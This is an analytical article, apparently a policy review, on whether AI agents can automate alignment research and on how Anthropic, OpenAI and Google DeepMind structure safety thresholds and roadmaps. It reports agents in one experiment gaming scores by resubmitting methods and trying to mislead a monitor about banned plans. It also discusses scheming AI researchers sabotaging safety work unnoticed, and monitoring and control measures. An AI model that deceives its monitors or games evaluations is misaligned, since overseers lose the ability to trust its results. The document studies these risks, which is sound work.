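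The most detailed test is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which covered ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix each problem in a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, shared the result and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A separate AI monitor checked each program before it ran and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied behaviour from a stronger model.

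Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model's benchmark score from 60% to 90%, for example, closed three-quarters of the gap. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which for two results of 80% and 20% would be 40%. A method scored zero overall if there was any benchmark it didn't improve, or if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

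The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher $150.

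The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans got one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates its score. The scoring rule also penalizes a single attempt heavily, because missing one benchmark means a zero. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero while passing the check on general abilities. Researchers at the leading labs, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better.

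On deception, the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal. The headline figures in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* make the difference look larger because they compare the agents' 85% with the humans' 20%, which is an average over six people's proposals.

Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the agents may not need experts to guide them. But the agents still depended heavily on human research done years earlier to decide where to look. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique, and in a single trial without the literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. The agents also relied on benchmarks that other people had built to measure their progress.

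Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a lab would need, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The result is impressive but narrow, because the early version already had some training relevant to alignment and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same automated audit that produced the final scores. Nobody tested whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

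### Can a lab trust the results?

Before a lab relies on AI systems to make later models safe, it needs good reason to trust them. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes two risks if these systems are misaligned: the lab could recognize that it can't trust them and lose its best tools, or it could trust them anyway and leave them able to sabotage its work unnoticed. According to the post, researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time to rule this out.

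Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the monitor about a banned plan. No cheating attempt produced a winning method. This is somewhat reassuring, but the second check, made after each run, relied partly on reading the agents' reasoning, and these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, as a scheming model would.

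AI systems that do safety research could mislead a lab even if they are honest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that much alignment research has no clear test of success and that people judge it badly. The most important example is the overall assessment of whether the next model is scheming. A lab can't safely put the model in a position to cause a catastrophe to see what it does, so someone has to decide how much the available tests prove.

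Someone also has to combine the test results. Suppose a lab runs five tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a scheming model. All five will miss it once in 100,000 times if they fail independently, but could miss it one time in ten if they share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues think using AIs as researchers makes shared flaws more likely, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval also leaves in place the errors that reviewers don't notice.

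In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith replies that a lab can begin with experiments whose results people know how to check. It can have AI systems use those experiments to improve the methods for checking everything else, including detection of scheming, and then extend its trust step by step. Chen and colleagues' experiment fits the first stage of this plan well because fixed benchmarks determined the scores, so they didn't depend on the agents' honesty or a reviewer's impression.

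The reply works for research of that kind but is weaker for the overall assessment, because someone must still judge how far better checking methods apply to a model that may behave differently when it matters. Control measures also leave this problem unsolved. They can stop an AI doing research from stealing weights, but even with every access restriction in place, a subtly wrong conclusion about safety can go undetected.

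A lab can therefore put off much of the search for training fixes, which AI systems already do quickly and cheaply. The automated work depends on benchmarks, security and methods for catching a dishonest AI researcher, so a lab can't safely delay those. Waiting also gets riskier as failures get harder to observe. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and fixing them could take many long runs. Automated researchers can run those experiments in parallel, but each round still takes days and has to finish before the next can build on it.

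## Do capability thresholds get safeguards built in time?

Security and good tests take a long time to build, so a lab has to start on them well before it needs them. Since 2023, developers have relied mainly on capability thresholds to prompt this early work. A company announces that it won't go past a certain level of capability without certain protections, and expects the commitment to get its staff to build them. At Anthropic this worked for defences against people seeking help with biological and chemical weapons, but it failed for the harder protections that came next.

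### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic's original rule on biological and chemical weapons was a typical *if-then commitment*, with five parts:

1. Threat: a person with, say, an undergraduate science degree uses a model to make and release a catastrophic weapon.
2. Threshold: a model can significantly help such a person.
3. Test: Anthropic checks how close each new model is to that level.
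4. Safeguard: a model at that level needs ASL-3 protections, which include filters on dangerous requests and tighter security for the weights.
5. Consequence: if the protections aren't ready, Anthropic delays the model until they are.

The rule has force because the company must delay a product if its safety work is late. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, describes Anthropic's first policy as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level.

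The test for whether a model has reached a threshold is the part most open to judgment. Anthropic at first used tests fixed in advance. In October 2024 it began requiring a reasoned argument that a model was still far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or signal danger too early. An argument can draw on more evidence, but the people who write it work for the company that has to stop if they find the model is too close to the threshold.

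Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. In a personal account from February 2026, he says such policies are meant to make companies work urgently on protections, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about what the risks are. He says that getting one company to pause while others carried on was never a core aim. METR's original proposal had an escape clause that let a company carry on if it thought its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else to stop it, provided it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

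Other developers soon adopted similar policies. One LessWrong contributor thought Anthropic's example had probably helped spread them, but already doubted that Anthropic would pause until it had sufficient safeguards.

### What the three companies require now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. OpenAI has rewritten its framework, and the April 2025 version, introduced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, still appears to be current. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added another set, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

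| Company and threshold | What the company has to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Already in force |
| Anthropic: AI that automates research | Carry out its own safety plans and publish its assessment of the risk | No fixed moment; Anthropic promises a delay only in certain competitive situations |
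| OpenAI: High | Sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | Before deployment |
| OpenAI: Critical | Sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | During development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model |
| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level | Apply safety and security measures | Before a model reaches the level |

These rules give companies very different amounts of time to build safeguards. At OpenAI's High level, the company can discover that a finished model is dangerous and build the missing misuse safeguards before releasing it. At Critical, the model is dangerous while it is still in training, so training has to stop if the safeguards aren't ready. Google DeepMind's rule requires the most foresight, since the safeguards have to be in place before a model has the dangerous ability.

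AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out another weakness in OpenAI's rule in April 2025. The framework lists kinds of safeguards but doesn't specify how sure the company has to be that they work, so in the reviewer's view it "isn't much of a commitment." If OpenAI sets that standard only after it has the model, its engineers know roughly when they'll face a review but not what they have to build to pass it.

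The same review called the Critical level for cyberattacks "extremely high". OpenAI placed Astra at that level about 17 months later. That August, OpenAI wrote that early evidence about Astra, together with the Hugging Face breach, had "added urgency" to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The threshold did prompt safety work, although the breach may have contributed as much. But much of this work came late, when the model was already at the threshold, and the rule is meant to get the work done beforehand.

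OpenAI also reserves the right to change its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), a news report on the new framework. Under its own conditions, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

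Those conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its standards, but the clause still makes planning harder. Suppose a team is eight months into a safeguard that takes a year, and a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak protections. The company may decide that a cheaper safeguard is enough. Managers who expect this have less reason to fund the full year's work at the start.

### ASL-3: a target Anthropic met

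Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, 20 months after its first policy and seven months after it published its plans for them. It acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it hadn't established that any model had crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved such strong defences against jailbreaks without something very like its policy. Researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, the filters at the centre of those defences, largely because of pressure from the policy.

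Inventing the filters was only part of the job. Engineers had to fit them into the live product and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partner companies serving Claude ran the same filters. These people worked in different departments, had other priorities, and didn't all agree about what was dangerous. A public goal backed by leadership gave them a reason to cooperate. The executive responsible for the policy also met regularly with their departments.

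Anthropic also benefited from publishing a report on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says the company learned where its defences were weakest by compiling it. When somebody later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

This is good evidence that a threshold can lead a company to build a safeguard, but whether the effort was well spent is less clear. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether these particular safeguards deserved so much of the company's energy. More than nine months after activating them, and after paying for a large randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had built the safeguards before the risk was proven, as the rule was meant to ensure, and couldn't tell afterwards how much harm they had prevented.

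The security half of ASL-3 went less well. Some staff believed the standard had to stop even a skilled employee with authorized access from stealing the weights, while others thought it required less. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop. Until then, it had excluded only the most sophisticated ones working for a state.

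Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change. The danger at this level comes from many people getting unfiltered help with weapons, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak that spreads online than through a theft by one of a few employees. Karnofsky adds that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. Still, Anthropic met this deadline partly by narrowing the target just beforehand, so the security work is much weaker evidence that thresholds get safeguards built in time.

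He also worries that the target displaced other security work. Anthropic put great effort into protecting the weights, especially by limiting how much data can leave its network. He thinks these limits were probably a good bet, but the company may have neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

### ASL-4: a target out of reach

Anthropic never described ASL-4 in much detail. Staff generally took it to mean protecting the weights from state-backed hackers, and perhaps making the filters withstand their attacks too. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years.

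Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protections in two years. Anthropic would have had to pause development, possibly for years, or restrict its models so tightly that the effect would have been much the same. He cites the research organization RAND, which drew up the five-level security scale and judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Hobbhahn also estimated that a lab couldn't fully reach SL5 within two to three years. By the formula for the latest start date, Anthropic should already have been well into the work.

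The threshold then stopped creating urgency. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky says staff lost the focus that had driven their work on ASL-3.

An earlier rule might have helped here. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The change simplified the policy but removed a deadline for working out what came after ASL-3. Better tests would not have shortened the security work, though.

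If Anthropic had declared that a model was over one of these thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down, even if no other company did. Karnofsky thought this would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the abilities in question or that the protections were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

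Anthropic's public statements fit his account in one respect. Its ruling on Claude Opus 4.6, which it admitted was more subjective than it liked, came two weeks before the new policy. This doesn't show that pressure changed the ruling, but pressure could most easily change a subjective judgment.

Karnofsky concludes that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and when the company is unlikely to regret it. The defences against jailbreaks were ambitious but achievable. But Anthropic derived its ASL-4 goals from what would make the risk low, without establishing that anyone could reach them in time.

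This is one insider's testimony, and he had pushed for the change for about a year and takes significant responsibility for it. Outsiders can't check how much pressure he and his colleagues felt. He has some credibility on the faults of the old design because he helped promote it. But of the two cases he compares, ASL-3 was closer and better defined as well as more achievable, and any of these differences could explain why people worked harder on it.

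His account could also point to a problem with Anthropic's schedule for building models. If the ASL-4 goals correctly described what safety required, and Anthropic couldn't reach them in time, its models may have been on track to arrive before the safeguards they needed. Choosing an easier target may get more work done, but it doesn't remove that danger.

### What version 3 removed and kept

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023.

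| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safety levels, with a pause if the required protections aren't ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Argued cases instead of fixed tests; less detailed rules for ASL-3; a new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programs; two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
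| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause; safety roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; more power over outside reviews for the trust that helps oversee the company |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised threshold for AI research; disclosure whenever Anthropic redacts a public Risk Report |

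Version 3.0 removed the promise to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

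Anthropic kept the thresholds, the ASL-3 protections, the executive in charge of the policy and the channels for staff to report violations. But it now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Karnofsky argues that the old rules were meant to be advice to the world, a public assessment of risk and a work plan for one company, and that the advice made a bad work plan. The work plan is now in the roadmap, which contains public goals that Anthropic can revise.

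Anthropic's plan for AI that can automate research falls well short of what it recommends for all developers of such AI. It recommends that they make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe, and that their controls bind their own chief executives. Anthropic's plan includes experimental security projects, AI analysis of the logs from all critical development work, and outside review of its Risk Reports. The company says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI that advanced.

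It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

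That leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and they know little about one another's unreleased models. The promises therefore probably don't cover the usual situation. Karnofsky describes them mainly as a signal of good intentions, with little upside or downside.

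Later versions have mostly struggled to define the threshold for AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the rate of progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain each year, doubling the rate means making two years' gains in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

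In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is crossed only if progress speeds up in absolute terms. If progress would have fallen to half its normal pace without AI, and AI kept it at the normal pace, then AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold, because whatever was slowing progress might keep cancelling out AI's help. The reasoning is sound if the aim is to catch runaway acceleration. But the definition changed in April and again in July, which makes it harder to plan backwards from the threshold.

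### Was Anthropic right to drop the pause?

Critics' first objection is that Anthropic broke its word. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included version 3 in a list of complaints about the company because it dropped the commitment to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays the list and Amodei's reply, in which Amodei cited costly choices such as delaying the Mythos model and filtering biology requests very aggressively. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. He considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

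Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that the text always allowed for rivals who didn't follow similar rules. But he concedes that readers could easily believe Anthropic had made a firm promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Commenters on his post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed to an earlier definition of if-then commitments that included delaying a model if needed. One thought it would be odd to read that as a promise to delay only if everyone else did too.

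The critics are largely right about the history. Anthropic's summary of the October 2024 version described its commitment as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards." Only a reader who knew about the escape language would have understood that the commitment was conditional on rivals. That matters for planning as well as for honour, because staff who have seen one hard requirement disappear as it came close to applying may expect the next one to disappear too.

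The critics' second argument is that a company that stopped work at great cost would send a warning that governments couldn't easily ignore. Karnofsky thinks this might be true one day and doesn't rule out a pause. He objects to promising one in advance because a company may spend a long time unable to show that its models are safe or to convince others that they are dangerous. That had already been the situation with biological weapons for nine months. He argues that a company that stopped during such a period would look alarmist and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and hire. He also believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity.

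Karnofsky's argument is strong against a rule that forces a pause at the first sign of possible danger, but weaker against keeping some rule for when the evidence of danger is clear. He says he couldn't write down reliable conditions for a pause, because so much depends on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence convincing. That leaves the decision to the company's leaders, who would make it under the commercial pressures that the original rule was meant to resist.

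Another objection is that goals won't motivate anyone if there is no penalty for missing them. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to be enough in most cases. He thinks the old rule worked mostly through the same pressures, since in practice Anthropic never put its safety targets ahead of everything else. He also argues that achievable goals motivate people better, just as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record. Early evidence mildly supports him. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished one roadmap goal, on finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. But Anthropic had chosen that goal partly because it looked achievable, so finishing it early doesn't show that the new system would get harder work done.

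Some readers accepted the new approach but wanted Anthropic to keep the old promise until it became impossible to meet. Karnofsky answers that teams can't work from two incompatible plans, and that the old one was distorting decisions every day. He also thinks a last-minute change would have set a worse example for other companies by teaching them to drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

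On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet its threshold for AI research. It also disclosed that it had previously noticed this kind of acceleration only afterwards, according to Ghosts in the Machine's news briefing *Anthropic* (2026). On 9 November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, was probably still below the threshold. The next day, it declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that it was going by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than by what it had seen in current ones.

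Under the old policy, by Karnofsky's account, a finding like this could have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. The company made the finding nine days before its initial public offering, which raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This gives some support to Karnofsky's claim that people report bad news more readily when it doesn't trigger a drastic penalty, although a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose its risks.

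Critics can also cite this event. Anthropic declared that it had met one of its most serious thresholds, and then went ahead with the share sale. A statement about the company's risk-taking, signed by more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had come out the day before. Later that month, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, and Mathur reports that it was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. So a company without a binding rule can still slow down. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, and six weeks is far less than the years Karnofsky thought ASL-4 might take.

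The admission about noticing acceleration late is a problem for both versions of the policy. A threshold can set a deadline for safety work only if the company knows in advance that it is approaching. If Anthropic learns only in retrospect that it has crossed a threshold, any safeguard that takes a year to build will be at least a year late, whatever penalty the policy sets.

Anthropic's chief executive now wants rules that apply to everyone, as OpenAI's leaders did in their November proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Under his plan, regulators could block training and internal use as well as release.

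Rules that applied to every lab would largely remove the argument that a careful company only lets a careless one take the lead, but they wouldn't make safeguards quicker to build. If protection against state hackers takes four years and the models that need it are two years away, a regulator enforcing the threshold would have to hold every lab back for two years.

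## What is in a dated safety roadmap, and has it been kept?

When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, it put its plans for new safeguards into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. The list began with eight goals covering security, protection against misuse, alignment and policy, and Anthropic has since added four. By late November it had declared six of the twelve complete or broadly achieved, retired one and left five open.

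### How a goal is built

The goal on red-teaming is a good example. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and Anthropic already had a bug bounty programme that rewards outsiders for finding jailbreaks. In February it set out to build an in-house method at least as good as the programme's hundreds of participants put together. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals it has closed or changed, gives the terms:

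- Target date: 1 January 2027.
- Test: a report on whether the in-house findings are more substantial in aggregate than the findings from the bounties.
- Confidence: moderate, because Anthropic had a technical approach in mind but couldn't easily predict how the research would go.

The confidence levels help readers tell research from routine work. Anthropic was "highly confident" that it would start its new security projects and finish a report on data retention, neither of which depended on a discovery.

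Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets the rules for the roadmap. The goals are "not hard commitments", but the company promises to grade its progress against them in public. It can change the goals, though it will try not to make one less ambitious simply because it failed to achieve it. Anthropic hopes this approach will make staff prioritize the work, much of which needs several departments to cooperate and some of which conflicts with immediate commercial aims.

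Anthropic gives the complete roadmap to all full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. The public version omits details that could help attackers or reveal intellectual property, so outsiders can't fully judge whether Anthropic has met every goal.

Anthropic logs each change with its date and usually a reason, and archives the old wording. It hasn't always recorded changes this clearly. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the main change history for Anthropic's policy didn't explicitly flag that the company had dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in advance. Readers had to find the change in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page.

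### What happened to each goal

| Goal | First date | New date | Outcome by 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | | Done; two projects under way by 2 April |
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | | Done on 29 March; no successor goal |
| Mock secure research environment, Phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", without the physical security controls |
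| Roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | | Done; framework public by 10 June |
| Prototype linking outputs to a model's weights | 30 September 2026 | | Broadly achieved in full |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution (alignment) | 1 October 2026 | | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | | Open; set in October |
| In-house red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | | Done on 6 October 2026 |
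| Fully automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" in AI development | 1 January 2027 | | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI | 15 January 2027 | | Open; set in October |
| "Leveling up" security across the board | 1 July 2027 | | Open; widened in October |

Only one date has changed, and Anthropic hasn't declared any goal a failure. But the goals on starting projects, data retention and policy needed only a decision or a document, so they don't show whether setting a date helps get hard work done.

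The data-retention goal shows how little outsiders can learn from a completed document. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention" to protect sensitive information, but extending this to everyone would make misuse much harder to detect. In the goal's summary, Anthropic promised an internal analysis and new roadmap goals based on it. Under the detailed terms, it could instead announce within six weeks that it wouldn't set a new goal.

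Anthropic finished the report three days early and took the second option in May. It said it was already working on a major data-retention project for certain future models, and that other internal processes would keep the work moving. That may well be true, but outsiders no longer have a date to check the project against.

### The security moonshots

Anthropic's moonshots are ambitious projects meant to protect it from the world's best-resourced attackers. In February it listed candidates such as continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles and a system that would let employees use models without accessing the raw weights. It chose two others, and wanted working answers to each project's main open questions within six months.

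One roadmap item was a mock secure research environment, a very small simulation of how the company would work under extreme security. The plan included isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. Anthropic wanted to learn how much these measures would slow its researchers. Phase 1, an inventory of what the environment would need with a first analysis of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May.

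Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It wanted to use the resources for more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed."

Both reasons are sensible. If a protection will take longer to build than the time left, staff may do more good elsewhere. But Phase 1 was supposed to estimate how long the protection would take, so the delay left Anthropic relying on first impressions for another four and a half months.

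In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this project. It had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity. It had also looked at which systems would take longest to adapt to working without outside connections, listed the controls it needed and begun putting them into production. It had not focused on the physical security controls, but those belonged more to the wider project than to Phase 1. Anthropic's judgment therefore seems fair, although the public entry gives no timeline and no figure for the lost productivity.

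Anthropic now plans to run models in isolated environments soon. Mathur reports that the company has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. This doesn't necessarily contradict its doubts in May, because isolating a set of machines is easier than isolating a whole research organization.

The other moonshot deals with attackers who gain access to a model after training and alter it, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals. Anthropic wanted a way to sign each output to prove which weights had produced it. By the deadline, it had a prototype running on live systems. It had also begun signing all its internal model traffic, and this signing caught one rare, harmless fault.

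Anthropic then renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", because it thought it could be sure enough of the outputs without that approach. The change may be good engineering, but it also gives the company more freedom to decide what counts as success.

### Red-teaming, finished early

The automated red-teaming system is the best evidence that the roadmap can help Anthropic finish difficult work on time. Anthropic compared the system with bounties that ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison paired each of 8 bounty questions with each of 3 generations of classifiers, making 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

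The speed of testing matters for scheduling because Anthropic produces about one model every two months, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A six-week bounty leaves little time to fix the filters before the next model arrives, while a two-day test leaves time to find a weakness, retrain the filter and test again several times.

However, the published figures don't quite match the original test, which concerned the collective findings of all participants. They compare the system with the best single submission, which measures the strength of the top attack but gives little information about how many different weaknesses people found. If participants found ten separate ways past a filter and the system found one that worked better than any of them, the system would win the comparison, but fixing the weakness it found could leave the other ten open.

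Anthropic judged its own findings more substantial when taken together, and it plans to publish a fuller account. The goal also covered chemical weapons, but the reported comparison covered only biological ones.

Anthropic's longer-term aim was to stay ahead of even state-sponsored attackers, and outperforming bounty participants can't show that it has done so. It promised to set new goals whenever it met old ones, but by 24 November it had not added a harder red-teaming goal.

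### The alignment goal

Claude's Constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. The roadmap's alignment goal was to check systematically that the models' training and behaviour matched it. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the deadline.

| What Anthropic planned | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Done |
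| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against the Constitution | Did so, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely |
| Assess models' behaviour, using interpretability as well as other methods | Done; the safety documents for all recent models include interpretability evidence |
| Test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably with deliberately misaligned models | Did so, but less extensively than it had intended |

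Stopping the data check may have been reasonable, since a later re-run also flagged nothing. But that result could mean either that the data was clean or that the new check missed the same problems as the existing reviews. The check targeted only egregious inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect, so it would have been least likely to catch subtle ones.

The incomplete testing is more worrying, because trying the assessment on deliberately misaligned models is one of the few direct ways to find out whether it would catch a misaligned model. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts of the assessment, partly because they could take longer than a release allowed. It had high confidence in the rest, which apparently included this testing. It then reported success with interpretability but fell short on the testing.

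Anthropic had already changed the goal once, in July, in what it called a clarification. The original wording required it to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the changed version. If the company revises the text on 1 March and deploys the model on 1 July, the deadline moves from the end of May to the end of September. The new rule is looser, although it makes some sense to publish a revised text once a deployed model has been trained on it.

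Anthropic says it retired the goal so it could reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment. That could be the whole reason, but it retired the goal after the deadline with one part unfinished, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it was lowering its standards. Alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four areas without its own dated goal, though Anthropic still plans to update the public Constitution under the 90-day rule.

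### The policy goals

Anthropic met its first policy goal with a proposal, the Advanced AI Framework. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on the proposal on 10 June, three weeks before the proposal was due, and Anthropic marked the goal as met on 8 July. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wants qualified third parties to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency would be able to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk.

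Anthropic set two replacement goals in October. It is to propose by 15 December how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who pays them, what access they need and what protects their independence. It is also to publish options for dealing with the speed of AI development by 15 January, or explain why it decided not to. Anthropic can hardly fail the January goal, since an explanation would be enough.

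As of 24 November, the roadmap's log had no entries after 19 October, so it didn't yet show an outcome for the December proposal. Amodei's essay of 30 November covered both subjects, but he described it as an early outline of possible legislation.

### How the goals compare with the early-2027 date

One date connects the roadmap to model capabilities. Anthropic considers it plausible that, "as soon as early 2027", its AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. It has in mind fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. It expects to have finished most of its goals by then, and lists them:

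| Expected by early 2027 | State on 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Significant moonshot security projects | Prototypes built for both; physical security left out of one |
| World-class red-teaming and automated attack investigations | Red-teaming done; investigations due on 1 January |
| A policy roadmap, with advocacy for it | Published; two further proposals due |
| "Eyes on everything" in internal AI development | Due on 1 January |
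| Consistent alignment audits and other measures to uphold the Constitution | Assessments in use; goal retired |

The automated investigations would look for patterns across many users, with little or no human involvement. Anthropic wants to start with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. "Eyes on everything" would mean keeping central records of all critical AI development and having AI search them for threats from attackers, staff or the models themselves. The January goal is only to move towards that state, but in the early-2027 list Anthropic expects to have achieved it.

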